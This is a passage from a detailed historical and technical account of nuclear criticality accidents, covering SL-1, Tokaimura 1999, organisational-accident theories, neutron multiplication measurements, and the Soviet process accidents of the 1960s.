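The accident could have happened without the boron loss, which only made it somewhat worse. On 3 January, only half a percentage point of the original margin was still missing, equal to about 0.7 inches of central rod travel at General Electric's rate of roughly 0.7% per inch. With all its boron and no added cadmium, the core would have gone critical with the rod at about 17.4 inches, and at 20 inches it would still have been well over two dollars above critical. The burst would have been slower and probably smaller. The comparison is rough because the two companies calibrated the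 rod differently, but it agrees with the Board's finding that the central rod could always have started the reactor.

The other known fault was that the rods sometimes stuck. In the first 22 months, about 2.5% of the rod drops in tests and shutdowns went wrong. In the last month, 13% did. On 20 and 21 December the night orders required every shift to run the rods up and down to keep them free, but on the 22nd the crew had to leave them alone during a special power run. When the operators dropped the rods to shut the reactor down on the 23rd, two did not move, a third fell half an inch and stuck, and two fell cleanly. The crew drove the three stuck rods in with the motors. Combustion Engineering's project manager, who spent about half his time in Connecticut, testified that he had not known of any significant trouble with the rods.

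In its formal conclusions, the Board said only that both faults may have contributed to the cause and extent of the accident. Its chairman, Curtis Nelson, went further in a covering memorandum, saying that a "prudent operator" would have stopped running the reactor until the known defects had been thoroughly reviewed. He wrote that a larger margin might have made the lift too short or too slow to cause the burst. The calculation above suggests that restoring the lost boron would not have been enough to prevent the burst.

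Nelson's criticism of the supervision was better supported. Nobody outside the operating organisation regularly checked the reactor's safety. Combustion Engineering had no supervisors on the night shifts, because its budget didn't cover them and the Commission wanted experience of military crews running the plant by themselves. The project manager wrote in November 1960 to request written confirmation of this arrangement, but he had received no answer by the time of the accident. Everyone treated lifting the rods during a shutdown as routine work. Nelson also suggested that neutron counters, left on and audible in the reactor room, might have warned the men. They could have helped during a slow lift, but not during a pull that moved the rod from its critical position to 20 inches in a tenth of a second.

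### How investigators concluded that someone had lifted the rod

When the Board reported in mid-1961, it had seen the inside of the vessel only in photographs. These appeared to show that the central rod and part of its shroud, the metal channel in which it slid, had been thrown completely out of the core, so it was unclear how far the rod had been raised when the burst began. General Electric's crews lifted the vessel out with a crane and opened it in a heavily shielded workshop. They found the central rod jammed in its shroud at a position corresponding to a lift of 20 inches, plus or minus half an inch. The pressure had crushed the shroud around the rod at about the moment of peak power, and the rod had not moved within it since. The other four rods were down.

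This ruled out most other explanations. Hydrogen can collect above the water in a shut-down reactor, but an explosion there would have pushed on all five rods, and the one that rose was the heaviest. Specialists from the Stanford Research Institute examined the core and found that chemical explosives had not lifted the rod. Evidence for a manual lift came from the positions of the bodies, which indicated that two men had been standing on the reactor's lid, and from the handling tool, which was still attached to the central rack.

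Investigators still had to show that a person could lift the rod fast enough. It had to reach 20 inches before steam formed, about a tenth of a second after the core became critical. General Electric built a mock-up with a spare rod in a pool of water and had several people lift the rod with the tool from the accident.

| Type of lift | Time from 16.7 to 20 inches |
|---|---|
| Maximum effort, tool gripped near the bottom | 45–49 milliseconds |
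| Stuck rod suddenly released | 56 milliseconds |
| Casual lift, rod pulled all the way out | 75 milliseconds |
| Maximum effort, tool gripped in the middle | 77 milliseconds |
| Maximum effort, tool gripped at the top | 94 milliseconds |
| Steady lift that best fits the burst (computer simulation) | 125 milliseconds |

Even a casual lift was faster than the accident required. In the simulation, a rod lifted at that speed passed 20 inches before the power peaked. The mock-up had no shroud, so the real rod may have moved more slowly for the same effort. A quick tug also fitted the evidence, if the man then let the rod coast or tried to stop it.

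The tests contradicted part of the Board's reasoning. Nelson had thought an accidental lift extremely improbable because the rod would have had to move at close to the highest speed a person could manage. His Board had estimated the required speed at about 24 inches per second, close to the roughly 26 given by General Electric's best fit. But in the tests, a casual lift averaged 44 inches per second over the same stretch.

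General Electric concluded that someone had lifted the rod by hand with less than maximum effort, but acknowledged that it lacked positive proof. It did not try to explain why anyone would lift the rod 20 inches instead of two.

Nelson suggested that the rod had stuck and then come free while one or more of the men were pulling hard. This would explain the distance, because at the speeds in the tests a rod that suddenly broke loose would travel about nine inches before a man could react. He pointed out that the bowed boron strips might have squeezed the shrouds. Combustion Engineering thought this unlikely, because the central rod was surrounded by assemblies with two strips each and should have been affected most, yet it had the best record of the five. In the previous six months it had dropped successfully 130 times and hesitated once, and it had also fallen cleanly on 23 December. A stuck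 rod is still the most natural explanation for such a long lift, but no physical evidence shows that this one stuck.

### The rumours of a deliberate act

Stories have long circulated that one of the men pulled the rod on purpose, to kill himself or a colleague. The Board considered sabotage and found no evidence of it. It also stated that nothing showed the crew had departed from the prescribed procedure, but General Electric later found the rod 16 inches above the procedure's limit.

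The physical evidence gives the rumours little support. The crew was doing a scheduled job that required lifting this rod, so an accident would need no further coincidence. Someone who wanted to wreck the reactor would presumably have pulled hard and kept pulling, but the measurements fit a weaker or interrupted lift. He would also have needed to know that this one rod could start the reactor, which the staff had measured but the procedure did not mention. None of this rules out a deliberate act, because a weak or interrupted lift leaves the same traces whatever the motive. But an ordinary mistake could also explain the lift, and the investigation found no evidence of the rumoured motive.

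### Two earlier accidents with rods lifted by hand

SL-1 was the third recorded accident in which someone had lifted a control rod by hand, although most people in the field believed it was the first. Thompson and Beckerley (1964) corrected this belief in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a reference work prepared for the Atomic Energy Commission. They thought the accident had happened partly because "no one has bothered to set down the lesson", so that a reactor designed several years after the first case had the same flaw.

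Their text does not name the earlier two, but a table in the same chapter lists four accidents in which rods came out "manually or by abnormal means". Besides SL-1, these are the Water Boiler, a small research reactor at Los Alamos, in December 1949; ZPR-1, a critical assembly at Argonne, in June 1952; and NRX, a Canadian research reactor, in December 1952. At NRX the rods rose after an operator opened the wrong valves, so the two cases by hand are almost certainly the Water Boiler and ZPR-1. The Water Boiler operator was testing new rods by lifting them before their drives were fitted.

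The ZPR-1 accident resembled SL-1 much more closely, because someone pulled out the central control rod by hand. The assembly produced 1.22 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Four people received doses of 136, 127, 60 and 9 rep, and all survived. Argonne, where the accident happened, began designing SL-1 about three years later. The new reactor had a central rod that could start it alone, and a drive that crews could reconnect only by lifting that rod. Argonne had not turned the lesson of its own accident into a design requirement.

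### The strongest-rod rule

The standard rule for power reactors came to require that a shut-down core stay below critical with its most effective rod fully out and all the others in. American design criteria have called for a margin for stuck rods since 1971, and American operators now calculate the shutdown margin assuming that the most effective rod is out.

By this measure SL-1 never had a shutdown margin. Combustion Engineering calculated a margin of 2.9%, but that assumed all five rods were in. With the central rod at 20 inches, not yet fully out, the core was 2.4% above critical.

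The rule protects against a rod that jams during a shutdown as well as one that somebody lifts by mistake, and SL-1 was exposed to both. In December 1960 it ran with all five rods raised about 19 inches. If the central rod had jammed there, the other four could not have kept the core shut down once it had cooled and its xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. On 23 December three rods failed to drop properly, and the central rod happened not to be one of them.

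Designers can meet the rule by using more rods, so that each controls a smaller part of the core. Changing the maintenance procedure solves only part of the problem. When Combustion Engineering wrote its interim report, it had already built a new drive that crews could connect without raising the rod, and was about to test it. The new drive would have removed the reason for lifting the rod on 3 January, but a jammed central rod would still have left the core able to go critical.

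Under the rule, a shut-down reactor can go critical only if at least two rods are out, much as the double contingency rule in chemical plants requires two independent failures before criticality is possible. The rod rule doesn't protect a crew that raises a second rod while the first is still out, so work on several rods at once still depends on procedures and interlocks.

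## A safety procedure changed step by step: Tokaimura, 1999

A reactor that meets the strongest-rod rule stays shut down with any one rod lifted. Similarly, the uranium plant at Tokaimura, a village about 120 km north-east of Tokyo, had two separate protections, either of which would have prevented an accident on its own. Over about six years the plant's operator, JCO, dropped both to speed up the work. On 30 September 1999, three workers were putting uranium solution into a tank meant for another job when the solution went past prompt critical. Two of them died.

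### The licensed process

JCO, owned by Sumitomo Metal Mining, mostly converted uranium enriched to 5% uranium-235 or less for power stations. A small building on the site took special orders. In 1984 the government extended the building's licence to cover enrichments of up to 20%, and most of its orders came from Joyo, an experimental fast reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999), based on a visit by three staff members two weeks after the accident, says the building was in use for about two months a year.

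For some of Joyo's orders, JCO dissolved uranium oxide powder in nitric acid to make a uranyl nitrate solution. The government had approved a sequence of fixed vessels for this. Workers put 2.4 kg of uranium into a dissolver, added the acid and pumped the solution into tall storage columns, from which they filled bottles for shipping.

The 2.4 kg was a licence limit for uranium enriched to between 16 and 20%, an amount too small to go critical even in a wide tank. The dissolver and the columns also had favourable geometry, meaning they were too narrow for the solution inside to go critical. *Case 3* (Iino, 1999), a teaching case for engineering students, describes such equipment at the plant as 117 mm across and 3.5 m high.

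One vessel in the building, a precipitation tank, was much wider, at 450 mm across and 610 mm deep. Workers added ammonia to the solution there when a customer wanted solid oxide. That reaction gives off heat, so a jacket of cooling water surrounded the lower half of the tank. The 2.4 kg limit was the tank's only protection against criticality.

### From the dissolver to the wide tank

Around 1993 the workers began dissolving the powder in 10-litre stainless steel buckets, which cut the dissolving time by about an hour. They still pumped the solution into the columns afterwards. According to *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), they used the buckets only for purified uranium at first, and JCO extended the practice to impure uranium in 1996.

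Using buckets did little direct harm to criticality safety, because a batch makes about 6.5 litres of solution and two batches don't fit in one bucket. But it let workers carry solution to any vessel in the room, not just to those connected to a fixed dissolver by pipes.

Sources disagree on some of the dates. The US energy secretary sent three American specialists to Japan in October 1999. Their trip report, which Richardson (2000) forwarded to the US nuclear regulator, appears to date the first use of a bucket to 1986. But it also dates the start of the plant's work with 18.5–19% uranium to March 1993, which fits CEA's date better.

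The sources also disagree about whether anyone responsible for safety approved the buckets. CEA reports that the company's safety group approved both changes. The American regulator, the NRC (2000), found that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions had approved the revised procedure without the safety management division's approval. Richardson's delegation learned that the licence required a safety committee to review such changes, and that nobody could find a record of a review. CEA is probably wrong on this point. JCO did not ask the government for approval either. According to the NRC, company spokesmen told the press that the company had not submitted the procedure because it knew the Japanese regulator would refuse it.

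A more dangerous change, unrelated to the buckets, came in the mid-1990s. The solution had to be uniform, but each batch came out slightly different. JCO had originally evened them out by cross-blending, putting a little of every batch into each bottle. The Japanese government's investigators dated a quicker method to 1995, in a chart reproduced by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues in *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*. The crew let the batches collect in the columns and mixed them there with nitrogen bubbles. Richardson's delegation saw a company procedure that allowed six or seven batches, about 15 kg of uranium, to accumulate in this way.

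That was about six times the licence limit. No accident happened because the columns were narrow, and from then on their shape was the only thing preventing one.

The crew of 1999 still found the columns inconvenient. The drain cock was only about 10 cm above the floor, too low for an ordinary four-litre bottle, and mixing with nitrogen was slow. The precipitation tank had a mechanical stirrer and made the bottles much easier to fill. The workers also told investigators that conditions in the building were bad and they wanted to get the job over with. New colleagues were due to join them in October, and they hoped to finish the dissolving in time to train the newcomers from the first step of the process.

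Tsuchiya and colleagues report that before starting on 29 September, the workers asked an expert in the management whether the change was safe. He said yes, apparently believing that the uranium was of low enrichment. Kobayashi and Tamura write in *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission*, an entry in a Japanese database of failures, that the company agreed to the change orally the day after someone proposed it. They add that the person who decided had misunderstood the solution's "concentration". They use the same word for enrichment elsewhere, so they probably mean the same mistake. In CEA's version, the supervisor asked a production engineer, who saw no need to consult the safety managers. Under JCO's manual, the safety managers' opinion on such changes was only advisory.

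| Period | Dissolving | Mixing | Uranium in one place | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed process | Narrow dissolver | Narrow columns | 2.4 kg | Mass limit and narrow shape |
| From about 1993 | Bucket | Narrow columns | 2.4 kg under the licence | Mass limit and narrow shape |
| 1995–1996 | Bucket | Narrow columns | About 16 kg | Narrow shape |
| September 1999 | Bucket | Precipitation tank | 16.6 kg | None |

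### Seven batches in one tank

Seven batches, each containing 2.4 kg of uranium, total 16.8 kg. Investigators later recovered 183 g of uranium from the flask the crew had been pouring from, so about 16.6 kg had gone into the tank, including 3.1 kg of uranium-235 at 18.8% enrichment. At 370 g of uranium per litre, the solution had a volume of about 45 litres. The IAEA mission and Richardson's delegation both reported 40 litres, but the IAEA also reports that the first four batches came to 26 litres, which implies about 45 litres for seven.

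In equipment of the width Iino gives, a neutron is never more than about 6 cm from the wall, and each litre of solution has about 340 square centimetres of surface through which neutrons can leak. In the precipitation tank, the 45 litres of solution were about 28 cm deep, with about 160 square centimetres of surface per litre. The water in the cooling jacket also reflected neutrons back into the tank, and at that depth the jacket surrounded nearly all the solution. According to CEA, the 16.6 kg of uranium would not have gone critical in the tank without the surrounding water.

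The plant's licence limit was 16 kg for uranium enriched to 5%, which the workers normally handled. CEA thinks they carried this figure over to the 18.8% uranium, although 16 kg of it contains nearly four times as much uranium-235. The workers gave another reason, which Tsuchiya and colleagues quote from the official inquiry. The columns had held 16 kg in 1995 and again in 1996, so the workers expected no problem with the same amount in the tank. Both explanations could be true, and in both, the workers relied on an amount that had been safe in earlier work.

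The crew also had no warning as they filled the tank. They added six batches, 14.4 kg in total, without an accident. The official inquiry put a normal lot at about 14.5 kg, or six batches. If the crew had stopped there, they would probably have bottled the solution and thought they had found a better method.

### The morning of 30 September

Ryan's *The Tokaimura Accident*, a case study for students, names the three men as Hisashi Ouchi, Masato Shinohara and Yutaka Yokokawa. They poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and came back the next morning to pour three more. Ouchi stood on the floor holding a funnel in an opening in the top of the tank. Shinohara stood on the stairs beside it and poured from a five-litre container. Yokokawa was at a desk a few metres away.

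At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh batch, the workers saw a blue flash. By Iino's count, they were on the fourteenth pour, with two pours for each batch.

The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute gave Richardson's delegation a preliminary estimate that the workers had been pouring about a tenth of a litre per second. Each litre added roughly a dollar of reactivity and raised the level in the tank by about 6 mm, so 6 mm of solution, or ten seconds of pouring, separated critical from prompt critical. A neutron counter next to the tank would probably have shown the chain reaction building up over the earlier batches, as the counters at Los Alamos did for Daghlian, but JCO had only gamma monitors.

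There is good evidence that the tank passed prompt critical, from the size of the men's doses and from two neutron detectors at a fusion laboratory nearly two kilometres away that registered the first burst. In experiments with similar solutions, a burst of this kind produces 4 to 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions, several times the number in the accident that killed Daghlian.

The gamma alarms went off in that building and in the two main fuel buildings, and everyone on the site evacuated. The reaction continued for about twenty hours.

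Ouchi received 16 to 20 gray equivalents, Shinohara 6 to 10 and Yokokawa 1 to 4.5. A gray is 100 rads, and the "equivalent" allows for the greater harm that neutrons do. CEA gives lower doses of 9.1, 5 and 1.2 sieverts, without explaining the difference. Ouchi died on 21 December, 82 days after the accident, and Shinohara died 210 days after it. Yokokawa left hospital after almost three months.

### An accident that the licence ruled out

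JCO's licence application included an analysis that concluded a criticality accident was not credible. The Science and Technology Agency, which regulated the plant, checked the analysis and agreed. The NRC quotes the finding as "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures".

No equipment failed at Tokaimura, but the precipitation tank was safe only as long as workers put just one batch in it. Richardson's delegation looked at the tank's dimensions and concluded that the safety analysis must have relied heavily on workers following the rules.

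Because JCO and the government believed the accident was impossible, they neglected several things that make people follow rules. The agency did not require a criticality alarm, an emergency plan or training on criticality. JCO officials told the delegation that workers learned the mass limits but were "not trained on consequences of criticality". So the workers knew the 2.4 kg limit but not that exceeding it could expose them to a lethal dose of radiation. The belief that the accident could not happen assumed that workers would follow the limit, but it also led JCO and the government to leave the reason for the limit unexplained.

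The agency also stopped inspecting JCO's plants after 1992. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby, the agency considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because the plant had not had any reportable events. Inspectors began monthly patrols in 1998 and visited the conversion building twice, but it was idle both times.

### What the inquiries concluded

The main Japanese inquiry published its findings in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), less than three months after the accident. It lists seven causes, from the pouring itself to the licensing and the missing inspections, and identifies a lack of awareness of the risk as the underlying cause. The committee was not fully independent, because it sat within the Nuclear Safety Commission, which the government had consulted before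 granting the 1984 licence. Less than a month before the accident, the Commission's chairman had told a conference that safety culture in Japan was "fairly high even as compared with those in other countries".

The NRC attributed the accident to weak regulation, a poor safety culture at JCO and inadequate training. The IAEA mission, which left before anyone could examine the room properly, attributed it only to "human error and serious breaches of safety principles" (quoted by Tsuchiya and colleagues).

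The most important disagreement is over whether the licensed process was adequate. The NRC considered it adequate and thought the accident would not have happened if JCO had operated the system as designed. The Japanese committee found fault with the procedure too. The second cause it lists is that the method for redissolving powder and mixing a whole lot "was not appropriate". The sixth is that the licensing reviewers had concentrated on equipment and never got an adequate description of that step.

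The committee had the better diagnosis. The licensed procedure was safe, but the company had to deliver about 40 litres of uniform solution while handling 6.5 litres at a time, and the reviewers had not looked at how people would do that. Cross-blending was the only recorded method that kept to the limit, and JCO abandoned it because it was tedious. A better-trained crew would have known not to use the wide tank, but it would still have faced slow mixing and a drain cock 10 cm off the floor. The committee recommended that companies assess in advance how practical a procedure is, as well as how safe.

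The committee was less convincing on motive. It presumed that a "decline of the ethical awareness in employees", caused by the company's pursuit of efficiency, was a dominant factor behind the accident. That may be true of the managers who kept a revised manual from the regulator, but it does not fit a crew that asked permission first and then worked within a few metres of the tank.

The chairman of the committee closed with a list of trade-offs that he thought nuclear policy had yet to resolve. In his view, efficiency falls as safety increases, people stop managing themselves when managers introduce manuals, and too strict a system of responsibility leads to cover-ups. He also conceded that he could not easily say which part of the system should have been changed to prevent the accident.

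Richardson's delegation had found traits in common between Tokaimura and the 21 earlier process accidents, seven of them in the United States, and the Department of Energy began to re-examine its own sites. The NRC, by contrast, reviewed the seven causes identified in Japan and decided for each that its own rules needed no change. Those rules did cover things that were missing at JCO, such as regular inspections and mandatory criticality alarms. But the review compared JCO's practice with American requirements. JCO's own written requirements would also have looked reassuring in such a comparison, since they included the 2.4 kg limit.

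### Rasmussen and the pull towards the boundary

Three theories of how organisations come to have accidents are the obvious candidates for explaining Tokaimura.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three edges. Beyond one the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work becomes unsafe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers push away from overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pushes lead towards the unsafe edge, so the work drifts that way over time unless something pushes back.

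Both pushes were present at JCO. Its sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* attributes the fall in sales to Japanese power companies, which had to lower their prices and began buying cheaper fuel abroad. The stirrer and the drain cock gave the workers their own reason to look for an easier method. Tsuchiya and colleagues explain the accident in terms close to Rasmussen's, and add the Japanese practice of kaizen, continuous improvement in which workers take the initiative. JCO had run at least four such drives to cut costs and improve quality, and it often rewrote its manuals after the workers had changed the method.

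Rasmussen also explained why an organisation with several layers of protection may not notice that it is losing them. When people breach one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Whether an action is safe then depends on what other people have already done to the remaining layers. The columns of 1995 fit this almost exactly. Overfilling them was harmless while the solution stayed in narrow vessels, but the 1999 crew took the lack of harm as evidence that the amount of uranium was safe.

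Rasmussen's account fits JCO less well in two respects. It describes experienced workers gradually moving towards the edge of safe work, but the movement at JCO was not continuous. The crews made uranyl nitrate for Joyo only in occasional campaigns and had not done so for about three years. NRC staff found that two of the three men had never operated this process, and these newcomers were repeating something they had heard about. Rasmussen also recommended making the edge of safe work visible and letting people learn to cope near it. Making the edge visible would have helped at JCO, but nobody can learn to cope near it in a tank where the last 6 mm of solution take it from critical to prompt critical.

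### Vaughan and the eroded seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 because hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had been finding damage to such seals since 1981. Each time, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe flight made a little more damage seem normal.

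The workers reasoned this way about 16 kg, relying on a past success instead of an analysis. The regulator did the same in 1997, when it treated a record without reportable events as a reason not to inspect.

But much of Vaughan's evidence has no counterpart at JCO. The engineers she studied saw a warning sign, the eroded rubber, and argued about it at length. The overfilled columns gave no warning sign, and JCO had no criticality specialists to interpret one. Vaughan also found that NASA's managers had followed its procedures and documented what they did, contrary to the popular view that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. JCO's managers kept a second manual that they expected the regulator to reject. Normalisation explains how the practice came to feel ordinary on the shop floor, but the secrecy towards the government was deliberate.

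### Perrow and the simple plant

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) fits the accident worst. Perrow, also a sociologist, argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Nuclear power stations were his leading example.

Once the solution was past prompt critical, events moved too fast for anyone to intervene. The plant was otherwise simple, with a few vessels in a row, and a specialist could have predicted what 16.6 kg of uranium would do in the precipitation tank. Perrow reserved the term "system accident" for unforeseeable combinations of failures, so by his definitions Tokaimura was not one. Only the cooling jacket resembles the hidden connections he had in mind.

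Among the other process accidents, the one at Windscale in England in 1970 supports Perrow's argument better. A deep trap that engineers had installed in the pipework to prevent contamination held back a layer of solvent, which slowly collected plutonium. Investigators struggled to understand the accident even after they knew which vessel had gone critical. No one had that difficulty at Tokaimura, where JCO could have prevented the accident by giving the precipitation tank a safe shape or by installing a stirrer at the columns. These remedies were cheap, so Perrow's pessimism does not apply to the plant.

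### Shortcuts that led to no accident

All of these explanations start from an accident and work backwards, which makes them prone to hindsight bias. Once the outcome is known, the buckets, the columns and the tank look like three steps towards it, but in 1993 the bucket was a way to save an hour. Rasmussen himself made the related point that people hardly ever follow instructions to the letter, so after any accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did.

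Another difficulty is that nobody has counted the shortcuts that didn't cause accidents. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes research on pilots who misread their instruments, often without consequences, either because they caught the mistake or because nothing else went wrong at the same time. According to the trip report, JCO's building produced 963 kg of uranium for Joyo between March 1993 and June 1998, about 400 batches' worth, using altered procedures for at least part of that time and without a criticality accident. Other Japanese companies practised kaizen, and the pressure on fuel prices would have reached every domestic supplier, so commercial pressure alone cannot explain why the accident happened at JCO. Without knowing how many of these companies bent their rules and had no accident, we can't tell from Tokaimura how dangerous drift is in general.

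The hindsight objection is strong against blaming the workers, and fairly strong against treating the bucket as the start of the path to the accident. It is much weaker against criticism of the overfilled columns. In 1995, anyone who compared the columns' contents with the licence and understood what the limit was for could have seen that the plant had been licensed with two protections and was now running on one.

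During the American visit, officials of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute asked how to tell whether a company's safety culture is deteriorating. Richardson's delegation answered that company managers and regulators should stay aware of what happens in operations. At JCO, the regulator's patrols had found the building idle, and the company's own files contained the written procedure that included the extra batches.

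## How the distance to criticality is measured, and how plants lost track of it

A neutron counter would probably have warned the crew at Tokaimura, because a subcritical system multiplies the neutrons that enter it, and multiplies them more the closer it is to critical. Physicists have measured the distance to critical this way since Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. Chemical plants relied mostly on weights, laboratory samples, level sensors and calculated limits, and several had accidents because one of these no longer matched what was in the vessel.

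### Counting neutrons on the way to critical

Suppose a neutron source sends 100 neutrons into a piece of uranium in every generation, and k is 0.5, so each neutron leads to half a neutron on average in the next generation. In the long run, each generation contains 100 new neutrons, 50 descended from the previous hundred, 25 from the hundred before that, and so on, which adds up to 200. In general, the total is the number the source supplies per generation multiplied by 1/(1 − k), so the count doubles each time the distance to critical, 1 − k, halves. The multiplier is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99.

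The count is awkward to use because it rises slowly at first and then steeply. Experimenters therefore plot its reciprocal, called the inverse multiplication, which is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality. They don't need to know how strong the source is or what share of the neutrons the counter catches, because dividing the first count by the current one cancels both, as long as the source and the counter stay where they are.

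The table shows a hypothetical assembly in which each kilogram of uranium adds 0.05 to k. The experimenters know the mass and the count, and calculate the last column.

| Uranium | k | Count per second | First count ÷ current count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.50 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 14 kg | 0.70 | 333 | 0.60 |
| 16 kg | 0.80 | 500 | 0.40 |
| 18 kg | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 19 kg | 0.95 | 2,000 | 0.10 |

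After the readings at 10 and 14 kg, a straight line through the two values in the last column reaches zero at 20 kg, the predicted critical mass. By custom, the next step adds no more than half of the remaining mass, here 3 kg. The experimenters then take another reading and redraw the line. The count at most doubles with each step if the prediction is right, and the unused half leaves a margin in case the prediction is too high.

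They may need that room, because real plots are seldom straight. *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which operators pull a control rod out of a reactor in steps of two inches. The count rises from 50 to 55 after the first step, and a line through those two readings predicts criticality at 22 inches. The later readings put it at about 13. A control rod usually has little effect in its first inches of travel, near the edge of the core, so the first step makes the reactor look further from critical than it is. The halving rule would have allowed the operators to go straight from 2 inches to 12, where the count is 500 and the rod is one inch short of critical. Operators who went three-quarters of the predicted way would have reached 17 inches, about 4 inches past critical.

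The plot's horizontal axis can show quantities other than mass or rod height. At TU Dresden in Germany, students raise the lower part of a training reactor's core towards the upper part and extrapolate to the gap at which the core will become critical.

### When the line points to the wrong place

The line's prediction holds only if the experimenters keep varying the same factor. BME (2020), a course text from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, explains that the chance of a neutron staying in the core depends on the core's size and composition and on the reflector. If the experimenters vary one of these and one of the others changes too, the earlier readings no longer apply.

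At 18 kg in the invented assembly, for example, the line gives a critical mass of 20 kg, so the halving rule allows another kilogram. Suppose someone first moves a reflector against the assembly, raising k by 0.06 to 0.96, and nobody takes a new reading. The extra kilogram then raises k to 1.01, a reactivity of about 1%, or $1.50 in uranium. The assembly is now past prompt critical, even though the team followed the rule at every step. A reading taken after the reflector moved would have shown the count jumping from 1,000 to 2,500.

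An accident at Los Alamos on 30 December 1958 shows how small a change in shape can make fissile material critical. It happened in a plant that recovered plutonium from waste, in a tank one metre across that normally held very dilute solutions. During the annual inventory, workers unknowingly washed plutonium-rich solids into the process. About 3.1 kg of plutonium collected in a layer of organic liquid floating on the watery solution in the tank. The layer was 203 mm thick, and McLaughlin and colleagues give the critical thickness as 210 mm.

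An operator switched on the stirrer, which pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the middle of the layer. The tank became critical in about a second and went past prompt critical. The operator, who was looking in through a sight glass, received about 12,000 rem and died 36 hours later.

Before the stirrer started, the tank was about five dollars below critical, which for plutonium means a k of roughly 0.99. A neutron counter beside it would have shown that something was badly wrong. But a plot of the count against the amount of plutonium would not have predicted the accident, because the amount didn't change.

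### Why plants worked from limits

Process plants are meant to stay far below critical, so their designers set limits in advance, based on experiments that others had done elsewhere. For example, an Oak Ridge team went to Los Alamos in early 1946 to imitate the deposits of enriched uranium that condensation or a leak might leave in their enrichment plant. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992) reprints an account of how they mixed cubes of a uranium compound with polyethylene blocks and extrapolated from the results.

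A limit of this kind protects people as long as they know how much material is in the vessel and the vessel has the shape the designers assumed. Measuring k in the plant would also have been harder than in a laboratory, because uranium emits few neutrons and a vessel often stands near others whose contents keep changing. Mayak and the Siberian Chemical Combine, a Soviet uranium and plutonium complex near Tomsk, had radiation alarms, but these were meant to get people out once a chain reaction had started.

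### Plutonium that stayed in the vessel: Mayak, 1962

Workers at Mayak recovered plutonium from sand, slag and used crucibles left over from making and casting the metal. They dissolved these residues in nitric acid in an open vessel 450 mm wide, too wide for its shape alone to prevent criticality. They could not measure the plutonium in each can of residue on the spot, so they assumed it matched the average of past batches, about 1% by weight. A typical can held about 5 kg of residue, which meant an assumed 50 g or so of plutonium, and the procedure allowed at most six cans per batch.

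In September 1962 one vessel received residues from smelting research that were much richer than usual. The first charge contained 318 g of plutonium, but only 11 g came out in the solution, leaving 307 g undissolved in the vessel. The operators then loaded a second charge containing 352 g. McLaughlin and colleagues call the first result "a clear sign of a very incomplete dissolution" that should have made the operators wait.

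When the vessel became critical it held 1,324 g of plutonium, about three times the limit, so the limit must have been around 440 g. The two charges were each below the limit but together exceeded it. They account for at most 659 g, so at least half of the plutonium came from somewhere else. The records are incomplete, but the operators probably added casting residue, which contained plutonium, while trying to neutralise the acid, since this was the plant's normal way of making the solution less acidic.

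Late in the evening of 6 September, the operators switched off the heating and the stirrer. Solids sank to the bottom over the next three hours, and at 00:15 the alarm went off. Nobody received a significant dose, possibly because the operators were on a break.

### Two wrong readings at the Siberian Chemical Combine, 1963

The accident of 30 January 1963 began with a tenfold error in recording uranium content. The plant was recovering highly enriched uranium from a dry waste material, in vessels that were safe only if they held no more than 400 g of uranium. The laboratory could report the uranium content either in grams per kilogram or as a fraction. It reported a fraction of 0.18, which is 180 g per kilogram, and the shift supervisor wrote down 18. An operator then loaded 7 kg of the waste, believing it contained 126 g of uranium when it contained about 1,260 g.

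The plant had a check that should have caught this error. After the waste had dissolved, the staff sent a sample to the laboratory, and an operator telephoned for the result. The laboratory gave him the figure for a different vessel, which happened to hold solution ten times weaker, so the result agreed with the incorrect record.

The next supervisor thought the solution was weak enough to reuse and had it poured over the next batch of waste. That batch was subject to the same recording error and contained another 1,255 g of uranium. By the plant's figures the vessel now held about 250 g, well within the limit, but it actually held over 2,500 g. The solution became critical as the operators transferred it in ten-litre portions to a vessel 70 mm wider. Four people standing ten metres away received between 6 and 17 rad.

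A similar coincidence occurred at Mayak in December 1965. The laboratory there had found 44% uranium in a batch of residue numbered 1726. An operator who telephoned for the missing result was given the result for batch 1826, 0.32%. Residues in that area were supposed to contain less than 1%, so the figure looked normal. He loaded about 2.2 kg of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kg.

In the second Siberian accident, on 2 December 1963, the liquid sensors worked as designed. The plant moved its solutions by vacuum, and some liquid always got into the vacuum lines. To keep it away from the pumps, engineers had installed two traps and a backup holding vessel, each 500 mm wide. Each had a sensor that started a drain when liquid reached the sensor. The sensors detected liquid by its electrical conductivity, because the engineers expected only water-based solutions, which conduct well.

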